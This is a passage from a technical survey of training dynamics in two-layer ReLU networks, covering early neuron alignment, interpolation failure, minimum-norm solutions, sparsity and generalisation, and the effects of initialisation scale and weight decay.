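The failure on these three points also depends on the starting weights and the activation. The theorem assumes |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖, so output weights cannot change sign. Without this assumption, some output weights change sign during early alignment. Neurons of both signs continue to cover all directions, and the network fits the points. With a leaky ReLU, neurons that are inactive on every point still move, some very slowly. A wide enough network then keeps neurons in the useful cones and fits the data.

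Networks without the condition on the starting weights can fail to fit more complicated data. In the 40-point experiment described earlier, which did not impose this condition, the labels came from a network of eight neurons. Soon after the first neurons began to grow, some cones contained no neurons. The trained network was equivalent to one with five neurons and missed two small bumps in the target function. Boursier and Flammarion expect that leaky ReLU networks would also fail to fit some datasets.

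### Why this does not contradict the infinite-width theorems

In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) proved the seemingly opposite result that if the distribution of neurons in an infinitely wide network converges under gradient flow, its limit is a global minimum. As in their theorem on classification, the neurons must be spread out at the start, and a neuron's output on the data must be a differentiable function of its weights. The second condition excludes ReLU networks trained on finitely many points.

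If the distribution of neurons converges, its limit is a global minimum as long as the neurons remain omnidirectional, meaning that every open cone of directions contains some of them. The loss is convex as a function of the distribution, so at any other limit, adding neurons in some direction would reduce the loss. Omnidirectionality ensures that some neurons are already near that direction, and they would grow exponentially because the gradient scales with their size, contradicting convergence. The argument fails if no neurons remain near that direction. In the three-point example, a positive neuron in any of four cones would reduce the loss, but no positive neurons are left in those cones.

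When a neuron's output is differentiable, the neuron's velocity varies continuously with its direction. The flow can crowd neurons together or spread them thinly, but it cannot empty a cone in finite time. With a ReLU and finitely many points, however, D jumps at the boundaries between cones. In the three-point example, a positive neuron does not move if it is just inside the region where neurons are inactive on all inputs. A positive neuron just outside that region is active on one point and turns away from the boundary at a speed that does not depend on its distance, so a gap immediately opens between the two neurons.

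In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks*, Wojtowytsch (2020) extended the convergence theory to the ReLU by replacing the finite training set with a smooth distribution of inputs. Turning a neuron slightly then changes its activation on only a small fraction of the data, so D no longer jumps. Wojtowytsch proved that a network that starts omnidirectional stays omnidirectional at every finite time.

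This alone does not guarantee convergence. At each moment, the residuals determine how fast a small neuron in each direction would grow. Wojtowytsch showed that the loss approaches its minimum if and only if these growth rates converge to a unique limit. A unique limit must be zero, because a non-zero limit would make the total squared weight grow exponentially, but it grows more slowly than linearly in time. It is not known in general whether the limit is unique. The proof also needs a technical condition that Wojtowytsch verified for two-dimensional inputs but that may fail in eight or more dimensions.

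The balanced starting weights in the three-point experiment are compatible with Wojtowytsch's theorem, so the outcome differs because the dataset is finite. Neither convergence theorem gives a sufficient width. Even when the flow cannot empty a cone, it can leave such a small fraction of neurons there that a network of realistic width has none.

### A threshold in the number of samples

In the three-point example, the failure looks like a defect. But if the low middle label were a measurement error, the least-squares line would be the better prediction. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a case where the labels do contain such errors. Their labels are

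y = v*·x + noise,

where v* is a fixed vector, the noise has mean zero, and the distribution of the inputs is symmetric about the origin. They prove that with enough samples, a network of any width stops short of interpolation and learns nearly the best linear predictor.

As with the noiseless linear teacher, symmetry gives D at zero output the same average for every neuron, ½Σv*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. With n samples, it differs from this average by an error of order

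√(d² log n / n)

at most, for all neuron directions at once. The bound can cover all directions because D takes only one value in each activation cone, and there are at most about n^d cones.

For every neuron to end up in one of two cones, D·x_i must have the same sign as v*·x_i for every training input x_i. Boursier and Flammarion assume that |v*·x| is at least of order ‖x‖/√d, so errors in D smaller than about 1/√d cannot change any sign. Setting the error bound equal to 1/√d gives a sample size of order d³ log d. This size is sufficient to pass what they call the optimisation threshold, the number of samples beyond which training no longer interpolates the data, but the calculation does not determine the threshold exactly.

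Above this size, only two extremal vectors remain, one close to ½Σv* and the other close to its negative when oriented along the neurons that settle on it. Positive neurons become active on exactly the inputs with v*·x > 0, and negative neurons on the rest. They keep these activation patterns until the end of training, so each group performs a least-squares fit to its own half of the data. If the two solutions are v₊ and v₋, the trained network computes

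max(0, v₊·x) − max(0, −v₋·x).

With many samples, v₊ and v₋ are both close to v*, so this function is nearly linear. It has only 2d free parameters, too few to fit n noisy labels. The theorem holds for α up to order 1/d, far larger than the initialization scales in many proofs of early alignment. It also requires Σ to be close to the identity matrix and |a_j| ≥ 2‖w_j‖ for every neuron at initialization.

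### Why missing the training labels can help

Each training label is the sum of the true value v*·x and a noise term. An interpolator has to reproduce both, so the noise affects its predictions at nearby inputs. For example, if a predictor copies the label of the nearest training input, its mean squared error on new labels approaches twice the noise variance as the dataset grows. Half of this limiting error comes from noise in the new label and half from noise in the copied label.

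Least squares averages the noise instead. Fitting d coefficients to n/2 points adds about 2d/n times the noise variance to the error on new labels. With d = 5, n = 5,000 and a noise variance of 0.09, the expected error is about 0.0902, compared with about 0.18 for copying the label of the nearest training point. Other interpolators can do better than copying, but in a fixed dimension their excess error often does not go to zero as n grows.

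To test whether training behaves this way in practice, Boursier and Flammarion trained networks of 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs with noise variance 0.09. Some of these inputs were almost perpendicular to v*, which violated the assumption about v*·x, and the random initial weights violated the condition on |a_j|. Each run took eight million steps of stochastic gradient descent. The sample sizes below are approximate.

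| Source of the labels | Interpolation stops at | Close to the best test error at |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, d = 5 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Linear, d = 10 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Average of five ReLU neurons, d = 5 | 2,000 | 17,000 |

Below the threshold, the networks fitted the noisy labels exactly and had a much larger test error than least squares. Above it, the training error rose and the test error fell, both toward the noise variance. For the linear teacher with d = 5, 31% of the neurons had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 with the least-squares solution at n = 500, compared with 91% at n = 5,000. The few neurons that remained unaligned grew to fit some individual points, which lowered the training error slightly, to about 0.082 at n = 8,000, but had little effect on the test error.

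Doubling the dimension multiplied the first threshold by about five, roughly in line with the predicted d³, but the second by about 27. Boursier and Flammarion attribute the larger increase to unaligned neurons, which their theorem excludes. Two values of the dimension are too few to establish a growth rate. The experiments also kept the width fixed, so only the theorem supports the claim that the threshold does not depend on width.

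Large steps could also explain the failure to interpolate, because they could keep gradient descent from settling at an interpolator even if it comes close to one. A test of this explanation continued a run with 8,000 samples while reducing the step size from 0.01 to about 10^−8. The training error stayed near 0.0815, which suggests that the network had instead reached a spurious stationary point.

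Networks with the smooth activation GELU also stopped interpolating with as few as 500 samples, and switching to the Adam optimiser gave similar results. The theory for smooth activations predicts interpolation at infinite width, so 10,000 neurons are evidently too few for it to apply. These runs also suggest that jumps in D are not the only cause of the failure. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that GELU makes noise hard to fit because it is almost linear near zero, where every neuron starts because the initial weights are small.

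This work was motivated by researchers' observation that larger models, in this case diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, switch from memorising their training images to producing new ones once the training set is large enough. It is not yet known whether early alignment contributes to that switch.

### The same kind of failure with a non-linear target

Holzmüller and Steinwart (2022), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, describe networks that also end up doing linear regression, but on data that a linear function predicts poorly. Their networks have one real input, standard random initial weights and zero initial biases, so all the kinks −b_j/w_j start at x = 0. If no training input is near zero, the network starts as one straight line on the negative inputs and another on the positive inputs. To learn a curve on either side,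 it has to move kinks past some of the data.

For certain datasets, no kink gets that far. At the start, the slopes of the two lines change at a rate proportional to the sum of the squared input weights, which is of order m. Their intercepts change at a rate that depends on the squared output weights, whose sum is of order 1. If the best-fitting line on each side passes through the origin, the network can fit both lines by changing the slopes alone, and the residual forces that move the biases vanish before the kinks have moved far.

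Holzmüller and Steinwart prove that each bias moves by an amount of order m^(−3/2), apart from small corrections to the exponent. The kinks that move farthest belong to the neurons with the smallest input weights. These weights are of order 1/m, so even these kinks move only by about m^(−1/2). A wider network is therefore more likely to get stuck.

Their simplest example has six points:

| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
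|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The best line on each side is y = 0, which gives a squared loss of 1. Six neurons could fit all the points, but with high probability the trained network never gets below this loss, so it does no better than a network that always outputs zero. In simulations with 10,000 runs per setting, the probability that a kink reached a data point fell roughly in proportion to m^(−1/2).

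More data does not solve the problem. Holzmüller and Steinwart show that this training method is not universally consistent, meaning that for some data distributions its expected error does not approach the lowest possible value as the sample grows. For a large class of distributions with a non-linear target, the network keeps performing two linear regressions as both the sample and the width grow, provided the width grows more slowly than the sample. Larger networks could represent the target more accurately, but gradient descent does not find the weights that would do so.

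The proof requires both lines to pass through the origin, which is restrictive. If all the labels shift by a constant Δ, the proof no longer applies once m is much larger than 1/|Δ|. For narrower networks and small shifts, the simulated probabilities stayed similarly low. The problem also occurred in a two-dimensional experiment with data on eleven rays from the origin, though less often than with one input.

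These networks train in the lazy regime, so early alignment does not cause the failure. With the constant coordinate included, every neuron starts along (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so most directions have no neurons initially. In the three-point example, the neurons start in all directions, but alignment turns them away from those needed to fit the data. Random starting biases would spread the kinks over the line, and a wide enough network could then fit the data without moving them. Holzmüller and Steinwart note that this would not by itself guarantee good predictions on new inputs.

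### When the failure is helpful

A network that stops short of interpolation predicts well if the part of the labels it has missed is noise, and badly if that part belongs to the target function. The linear teacher needs two directions, and early alignment leaves those two, so the network misses only noise. The six-point data are treated as noiseless, so everything the network fails to fit there belongs to the target. The eight-neuron teacher is an intermediate case because the network learned the target's overall shape but missed two of its bumps.

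Neurons that align to a few directions early in training can separate later, so the final network is not always too simple. With two teacher neurons and unlimited Gaussian data, both student neurons first turned toward the same direction and later separated, because even a small angle between them gave them different activation patterns. In the three-point example, the aligned neurons are all active on the same points, so they receive the same D and never separate. Additional inputs that fall between the neurons' activation boundaries can help the neurons separate.

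The training loss alone is not enough to tell whether the failure to fit the data is helpful or harmful. In the linear experiment, a mean squared error of 0.082 was a good sign because the noise variance was known to be 0.09. On noiseless data, the same error would mean the network had missed part of the target.

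## What few directions mean for the learned function and its generalisation

A network whose neurons share a few directions has simple weights, but its predictions on new inputs depend on the function it computes between and beyond the training points. If the input is a single real number and the network fits the data with the smallest possible weights, the theory describes that function almost completely. The description is coarser for higher-dimensional inputs, and in either case a simple function can still predict badly.

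### What a kink costs

With one real input, the neuron a max(0, w(x − t)) has bias −wt and a kink at t, where it changes the slope of the function by a|w|. If the norm leaves out the bias, the neuron's strength is |a||w|, which is the size of the slope change, wherever the kink lies. Summing the strengths of the neurons gives the penalty that Savarese and colleagues found, which is the total change in slope, apart from their correction for steep straight lines. If the norm includes the bias, the input-weight vector is (w, −wt), with length |w|√(1 + t²). The same slope change then adds √(1 + t²) times as much to the penalty, so kinks farther from x = 0 are penalised more.

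To simplify the theory, Boursier and Flammarion let the network add any straight line to its output without penalty. The direction a neuron faces then doesn't matter, because max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x) differ only by a straight line. Their experiments gave similar results with and without this line.

### Four points, three interpolators

The straight segments joining the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) have slopes 0, 1 and 2. The table compares three functions that fit all four points. Each is zero up to x = 1 and has slope 2 after x = 2.

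| Function between x = 1 and x = 2 | Kinks | Total slope change | Cost with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight segment | at 1 and 2 | 2 | √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65 |
| Parabola (x − 1)² | none, the slope changes gradually | 2 | 3.62 |
| Two lines that meet at x = 1.5 | at 1.5 | 2 | 2√3.25 ≈ 3.61 |

If the norm excludes the biases, all three functions have the same norm. So does any other interpolator whose slope rises from 0 to 2 between x = 1 and x = 2 without ever decreasing, which means infinitely many functions have the minimum norm. The average position of the slope change must be 1.5 in each of them for the function to pass through (2, 1). Since √(1 + x²) is strictly convex, concentrating the whole change at x = 1.5 gives a smaller norm than spreading it out once the biases are included, so the function with a single kink is the only minimum.

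The preference is weak, and it depends on where the data lie. Adding 10 to every input leaves the shape of the problem unchanged, but the costs with biases become 23.0870 for two kinks and 23.0868 for one. Far from zero, √(1 + x²) is almost a straight line, so spreading the kinks adds almost nothing to the cost. An optimiser would need to minimise the norm very precisely to distinguish between these two functions.

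If the norm leaves out the biases, the minimum-norm functions that fit the data differ only where the data bend the same way at two or more successive points. If the bends alternate between upward and downward, joining the points with straight segments is the only minimum, whether or not the norm includes the biases. The bends alternate in Maennel and colleagues' experiment, which used five points with heights 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A network with small weights joined these points with straight segments, but minimising either norm would give that result, so the experiment does not show which norm training favours.

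### When the smallest norm also gives the fewest kinks

Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with biases included, the unique minimum-norm interpolator has at most n − 1 kinks. Whether it has the fewest possible kinks depends on the data. One kink placed between two neighbouring points can replace upward bends at both, as in the example above. A run of k successive bends in the same direction therefore needs k/2 kinks, rounded up. The minimum-norm interpolator achieves this number if no run has more than three bends. Samples from a function with a few well-separated kinks meet this condition, but a long run of samples from a parabola does not. For some datasets with a run of four bends, which takes six points, the minimum-norm interpolator has more kinks than necessary.

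Classification is simpler than fitting exact labels. The network only has to output at least 1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones, which leaves more freedom, and a minimum-norm function of one input then always has the fewest possible kinks.

In an experiment with 200 neurons and a small penalty on the weights, including the bias terms in the penalty gave a function with two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When the bias terms were left out, the neurons pointed in scattered directions, one bend became almost smooth and an unnecessary kink appeared at x = 0. But when training started from small weights, both penalties gave sparse functions. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to gradient descent treating a bias term like any other weight, so its implicit bias applies to the bias terms even if the explicit penalty does not.

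A different penalty can favour few kinks much more strongly. In *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) raise the size of each slope change to a power p below 1 and add the results. With p = ½, the penalty is 2 for the two-kink function in the example and √2 ≈ 1.41 for the single-kink function, wherever the data lie. It is 10 for an approximation of the parabola with 50 equal kinks. When the network has a single real input, every minimiser of this penalty has at most n − 2 kinks and, for small enough p, the fewest possible. It also has the smallest total slope change.

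With several inputs, the minima have at most n neurons. For small enough p, they also have the fewest non-zero input weights and biases, which does not always mean the fewest neurons. Nakhleh and Nowak have no efficient way to compute how small p must be, and because the objective is non-convex, gradient descent may not find its global minimum. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2026) proves that a different algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, recovers a sparse network's weights exactly under certain conditions on those weights. That algorithm was designed to produce sparsity, so the proof is little evidence of how ordinary gradient descent behaves.

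### Several inputs: creases instead of kinks

A neuron bends the function along an entire line when there are two inputs, and along an entire hyperplane when there are d. These lines or hyperplanes can cross, so ten lines can divide the plane into up to 56 pieces, and ten hyperplanes can divide a ten-dimensional space into up to 1,024.

Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the one-dimensional formula to any number of inputs, again with free biases and a free linear term. For each unit direction u and offset b, let Rf(u, b) be the integral of f over the hyperplane u·x = b. This is the Radon transform, which medical scanners invert to build images. For smooth enough f and odd d, the norm is, up to a constant factor,

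∫ |∂^(d+1) Rf(u, b) / ∂b^(d+1)| du db.

With one input, the hyperplanes are single points and the formula reduces to ∫|f''(x)| dx.

The order of the derivative grows with the input dimension d, so a function needs to be smoother in higher dimensions to have a finite norm. Ongie and colleagues show that the norm is finite if all derivatives up to order d + 1 have finite integrals. A bump of fixed height and radius ε has a norm proportional to 1/ε.

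The picture of joining the dots with straight lines does not extend to functions of two or more inputs. Ongie and colleagues show that such a function generally has infinite norm if it is piecewise linear and zero outside a bounded region. For example, a tent over a square base has creases that end at the edge of the base, but a neuron's crease is an infinite line. No shallow ReLU network of finite width can exactly represent even max(0, x₁, x₂), whose three creases each start at the origin. Ongie and colleagues also give a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can represent with small weights, but that no shallow network can represent with a finite norm.

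### How many neurons does a minimum-norm fit need?

Parhi and Nowak proved in 2021 that with free biases, some minimum-norm fit uses no more neurons than there are data points. Other minimum-norm fits may use arbitrarily many, as the one-dimensional example shows. *Compositional Function Spaces for Deep Learning* (Parhi and Nowak, 2026) proves a related result for deep ReLU networks, in which the sufficient width depends on the square of the number of data points.

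When the norm includes the biases, every minimum-norm interpolator has finitely many directions, because it has at most one for each activation cone and sign. de Dios and Bruna (2020), in *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks*, established this for the variation norm, and Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, explain where those directions lie. Their argument assigns a number p_i to each training example and considers the function

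η(u) = Σ_i p_i max(0, u·x_i)

on unit vectors u. Suppose η never leaves the range from −1 to 1. For a network that fits the labels, with neurons of signed strength c_j along u_j,

Σ_i p_i y_i = Σ_j c_j η(u_j) ≤ Σ_j |c_j|.

The left-hand side is the same for every interpolator, so it is a lower bound on the total strength. An interpolator reaches this bound only if η is 1 at every neuron with positive strength and −1 at every neuron with negative strength. For a suitable choice of the p_i, the bound equals the minimum total strength, so the neurons of every minimum-norm interpolator lie at the maxima and minima of η.

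The function η has the same form as the landscape G from early alignment, with p_i in place of y_i/n. Early alignment turns neurons toward the peaks and valleys of G, while the minimum-norm interpolator has its neurons at the peaks and valleys of η. These directions can coincide on symmetric data, but they generally differ, and then neurons must turn again later for the network to reach the minimum-norm interpolator.

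Sparsity does not guarantee uniqueness, as Del Grande and colleagues point out. One example has four inputs in the plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), all with label 1 and no constant coordinate. Setting every p_i to 1/√2 gives η(u) = (|u₁| + |u₂|)/√2, which reaches 1 only on the four diagonals, where G also peaks. The minimum total strength is 4/√2 ≈ 2.83. Two neurons on opposite diagonals can achieve it, and so can four neurons, one on each diagonal. Their paper's sufficient conditions for uniqueness require |η| to be 1 only at the network's own directions and its neurons' output vectors on the data to be linearly independent. Under further conditions, slight label noise and a small weight penalty leave the number of directions unchanged and move them only slightly.

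The bounds that cover every minimum-norm interpolator are loose. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) gives explicit formulas for comparing them. For ten points in general position in the plane, de Dios and Bruna's bound is 92 directions and Del Grande and colleagues' is 180, although some minimum-norm interpolator uses at most about ten.

These results all describe solutions of an optimisation problem, and gradient flow need not reach them, as the three-point dataset and the single teacher neuron showed. The bounds show what a bias toward small weights would imply, but they do not show whether a particular dataset and starting point produce that bias.

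### A generalisation guarantee from few pieces

In *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022) study gradient flow on the logistic loss for classification with one real input. The labels are the sign of a teacher network with r neurons, so they switch at most r times along the line. They prove that if the loss falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, the student network's direction converges to that of a network with at most 32r + 67 linear pieces, whatever the student's width and starting weights. For a ten-neuron teacher, the bound is 387 pieces. They chose a simple proof over the best constants.

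Safran and colleagues show that the KKT conditions for maximizing the margin allow at most a constant number of kinks within a stretch of examples that share a label. There are at most r + 1 such stretches, so the total number of kinks is at most proportional to r. This bound holds even if the KKT point does not have the largest possible margin.

Few pieces limit how well the classifier can memorise. A continuous function with 387 linear pieces crosses zero at most 387 times (unless it is zero along a whole piece), so it cannot produce alternating labels on many more points than that. Standard learning theory then says that the error on new examples is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples is at least

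C (r log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

for a universal constant C. The student's width does not appear in this bound.

To prove that training reaches the required loss, Safran and colleagues use unusual starting weights. The standard deviation of the hidden weights grows at least as fast as n², while the output weights are tiny. The kinks then hardly move until the network classifies every example correctly. The sufficient width does not depend on n, but it is large. For inputs between −1 and 1, a five-neuron teacher, a shortest constant-label interval of length 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 620,000 neurons. Some excess width is necessary with random starting weights, because a student with fewer than about 1.3r neurons can fail with probability at least one quarter, however many examples it has.

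This way of proving a guarantee does not extend directly to regression. Classification error depends only on the sign of the output, but in regression a function with two pieces can have an arbitrarily large error if the pieces are steep enough. Liang and colleagues note this limitation of their own bound on the number of directions, and that bound also grows with the number of training examples. Generalisation bounds for regression usually depend on the size of the weights. Boursier and Flammarion likewise write that the benefit of sparsity for generalisation "remains unclear".

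### When the variation norm beats a kernel

A kernel method can use the same ReLU neurons, but with fixed directions, which we take to be spread evenly over the sphere. Let p(u) be the output weight given to direction u. The kernel method penalises the average of p(u)², whereas the variation norm is the smallest possible average of |p(u)|, where p may concentrate on single directions. If a function spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over all directions, both penalties equal 1. Spreading the same total over only 1% of the directions leaves the variation penalty at 1 but raises the kernel penalty to 100. Putting it all on a single neuron still gives a variation norm of 1, but the kernel norm becomes infinite.

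The variation norm therefore has the advantage when the target depends on only a few unknown directions of the input. Bach's analysis of convex neural networks shows that methods based on this norm can adapt to such a target, while the corresponding kernel methods cannot. Chizat and Bach's experiment with irrelevant input coordinates, described earlier, is an example. Choosing a different kernel cannot remove the difference entirely, because no kernel method has the shallow network's norm, as Ongie and colleagues show.

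Functions with small variation norm are also easy to approximate with finite networks, even in high dimension. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) cites an error of order m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) for a network of width m with d inputs. With 100 inputs, halving this error takes about four times as many neurons. The paper also bounds the error of minimum-norm interpolators when the labels are exact values of a function with finite norm, and shows that the rate cannot be improved as the data become dense. Results are less favourable when the labels are noisy or the target does not suit the norm.

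### Targets that need many directions

In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) examine why feature learning helps modern architectures classify images but makes fully connected networks perform worse than they do under lazy training. They attribute the worse performance to sparsity. If the target is constant or changes smoothly along some directions of input space, a network with few neuron directions replaces that smooth behaviour with creases. Their experiments show that feature learning on images can give sparser and less smooth predictors.

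The four inputs on the circle show how large this effect can be. Suppose the true function equals 1 everywhere on the unit circle. The table gives the predictions of four networks halfway between the training inputs.

| Network that fits all four labels | Total strength | Output at 45° | Output at 135° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons on one diagonal | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Four equal neurons on the diagonals | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
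| Kernel method with evenly spread directions | 3.11 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Equal neurons in every direction | 3.14 | 1 | 1 |

The sparsest network generalises worst, and the network with the correct function has the largest total strength of the four. If the network is wide, gradient flow from tiny weights ends close to the network in the second row. Each positive neuron starts active on two neighbouring inputs, turns to the diagonal between them and stays there. The four resulting groups have roughly equal strength. This network's 29% error between the data points is due to alignment, since training only the output weights, with the evenly spread starting directions left fixed, would have given a nearly perfect fit.

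With more training points around the circle, the creases shrink and the error falls. The network can therefore match a kernel method's accuracy here, but its preference for few directions means it needs more examples to do so. In classification, few directions can also make a network easier to fool, as happened with the clustered data.

### Noisy labels

Fitting noise exactly can cause larger errors when the interpolator has few kinks. Consider the points (0, 0), (0.1, 1), (1.1, 1) and (1.2, 0), and suppose the true function is 0.5 everywhere, so the labels contain noise of ±0.5. Connecting neighbouring points with straight lines keeps the function between 0 and 1, with a downward bend at each of the two middle points. A single kink can replace these two bends. The function then rises with slope 10 through (0.1, 1), reaches 6 at x = 0.6, and comes down through (1.1, 1).

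The spiked function has the same total slope change as the segments, 20. With biases included, the norm penalty is 23.3 for the spiked function and 24.9 for the segments, so the spiked function is the minimum-norm interpolator as well as the sparsest. If the close pairs are 0.01 apart instead of 0.1, the spike reaches 51.

Such spikes are rare in random data because they need two close pairs, one on each side of an ordinary gap. If each pair has to be closer than a small fraction g of the average spacing, the chance is of order g², and the spike's height is of order 1/g. Spikes from pairs ten times closer are a hundred times rarer and ten times higher, so they add a tenth as much to the mean absolute error but just as much to the mean squared error. As the dataset grows, ever closer pairs appear, so the contributions to the squared error keep adding up.

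This agrees with the theorems in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023). For minimum-norm interpolators of noisy data with one real input, the mean absolute error stays comparable to the noise with high probability, but the mean squared error grows without bound as the number of samples increases. The mean absolute error also diverges when averaged over all possible training sets. A single pair of closely spaced points at either end of the data can cause large errors, because the line through their noisy labels can continue steeply beyond them.

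The same interpolator can therefore generalise under one measure of error but not another. The result also assumes that training reaches the minimum-norm interpolator, which nobody has proved for gradient flow on noisy data of this kind. In the experiments with noisy linear labels, networks trained on enough samples did not interpolate the data, and this lowered their test error.

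## Larger initial weights, weight decay, noise and other optimisers

Most of the proofs so far assume gradient flow from tiny, balanced weights. Ordinary training starts from larger weights, takes finite steps, and often includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights that shrinks them at every step. Neurons can still gather along a few directions under these conditions, but often for different reasons.

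### How small is small for a wide network?

The more neurons a network has, the smaller its initial weights must be to avoid lazy training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) work out this dependence in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*. Suppose the output weights start with standard deviation β₁ and the input weights with standard deviation β₂. While the weights stay near their starting sizes, m neurons can together produce outputs of order mβ₁β₂ at most. If this product is larger than the labels, small adjustments to the weights are enough to fit the data, and training is lazy. With 10,000 neurons and β₁ = β₂ = 0.1, the product is 100. With β₁ = β₂ = 0.001, it is 0.01, so the neurons must grow before they can fit labels of size 1.

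A network can also avoid turning its neurons by enlarging only its output weights. These can grow to about β₂ before the input weights have to change much, and by then the output can reach order mβ₂². The neurons therefore have to turn only if both mβ₁β₂ and mβ₂² are far below the size of the labels.

Luo and colleagues let β₁ and β₂ vary as powers of m and take the width to infinity. They prove that the change in the input weights, relative to their starting size, tends to zero on one side of the resulting boundary and grows without bound on the other. The proof for the second case assumes that training reaches a low loss, and uses the fact that, by balancedness, an output weight can grow only if its neuron's input weights grow too.

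Weights can move far relative to their initial size without aligning in a few directions, and the evidence for condensation on that side of the boundary is experimental. Luo and colleagues trained networks of up to a million neurons on four data points with one-dimensional inputs, and networks of up to 250,000 neurons on MNIST. Beyond the boundary, the directions became more concentrated as the width grew, while on the boundary the concentration hardly changed.

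He initialisation, a common default for ReLU networks, falls on the lazy side for very wide networks. Xavier initialisation lies on the boundary, as does the scale α/√m that many theorems use, if α stays fixed as the width grows. In those theorems, condensation comes from making α small, not from adding neurons.

### Unequal layers

The two layers affect the outcome differently. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) describe this using the difference a_j² − ‖w_j‖², which gradient flow conserves. They call a start upstream if the difference is positive and downstream if it is negative. In an upstream start, the large output weight makes the input weights learn quickly, while in a downstream start the output weight learns quickly and the input weights hardly change direction.

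For a neuron with output sign s and strength p = |a| ‖w‖, the equations without balance are

du/dt = s (|a|/‖w‖) (D − (u·D) u) and dp/dt = s (a² + ‖w‖²) u·D.

The table applies them to a neuron with positive output weight that starts 60° from a fixed vector D of length 1. In each case, the neuron's strength grows from 0.001 to 0.01.

| Start | Output weight | Length of input weights | Time needed | Final angle to D |
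|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 5° |
| Balanced | 0.032 | 0.032 | 1.4 | 16° |
| Downstream | 0.001 | 1 | 0.02 | 60° |

The upstream neuron aligns best and finishes first. Its input weights need to move only a short distance, though this is ten times their original length.

Experiments by Kunin and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained wide ReLU networks on labels from a narrow teacher, varying the overall scale of the initial weights and the balance between layers. Small upstream initialisations gave the lowest test loss. The neurons' activation patterns changed greatly while the weights as a whole moved little. In a linear network, by contrast, an upstream initialisation produces lazy training, because rotating a neuron's weight vector does not change which inputs it responds to.

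However, faster alignment does not always lead to fewer directions. Balanced neurons grow exponentially, which magnifies small differences in growth rate, whereas an upstream neuron's strength grows in proportion to time. In the example with two inputs 127° apart, the slower group of neurons becomes negligible as α goes to zero if the weights are balanced. If the weights start strongly upstream, the slower group has about 89% of the faster group's strength while the residuals are still close to the labels, because that is the ratio of their growth rates.

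The difference is larger for orthogonal inputs, where balanced training gives a sparse network only because a few neurons grow first. Upstream weights strengthen alignment, but from a strongly upstream start all the neurons grow together, so the trained network keeps nearly all the directions that remain after early alignment. Downstream weights, which Boursier and Flammarion's theorem excludes, weaken alignment.

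Kunin and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic, although their equations do not cover such networks. Smaller initial weights in the embedding, which held less than 6% of the parameters, shortened the delay between memorising the training data and generalising.

### Weight decay can align neurons after the data are fitted

In lazy training, the residuals vanish before the neurons can change direction, but weight decay keeps the residuals from vanishing completely. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the small remaining residuals can slowly align the neurons.

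Their main experiment uses four noiseless samples of a function with two kinks, 0.2 max(0, x − 1/3) + 0.2 max(0, −x − 1/3):

| x | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2/15 | 0 | 0 | 2/15 |

The network has 200 neurons, and all its weights and biases start with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Training consists of 80,000 full-batch updates with step size 0.1 and weight decay λ = 0.001. It passes through three stages:

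- Fitting: the loss reaches its minimum at epoch 447, while the neurons still point in many directions.
- Compression: the neurons' strengths shrink until they level off at about epoch 16,000. The directions have begun to narrow but remain dispersed.
- Condensation: between then and epoch 80,000, the active neurons form tight groups. Two groups contribute nearly all of the output, and the learned function comes close to the target.

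The test loss falls long after the network has fitted the training data. Without weight decay, the network with the same large starting weights fitted the samples equally fast, but its neurons never gathered into groups. With small starting weights (standard deviation 0.005) and no weight decay, the neurons also formed two dominant groups, but fitting took longer.

### The residual correlation field

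The mechanism depends on a function that Xu and colleagues call the residual correlation field. Up to sign, it is

q(u) = u·D = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − h(x_i)) max(0, u·x_i).

This is the landscape G from early alignment, with the current residuals replacing the labels, and it turns the neurons in the same way. For n samples with one real input each, it has at most 4n peaks and valleys, provided that D is non-zero in every cone with an active input.

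Weight decay determines how large the field is after fitting. It pulls the outputs toward zero, and the gradient of the data loss pulls them back toward the labels. The two balance when the vector of residuals is about

λ (K + λI)^(−1) y,

where K is the n × n matrix that describes how a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. For a single example, K is a number k and the residual is λy/(k + λ). With λ = 0.001 and k = 1, the network misses the label by about 0.1%.

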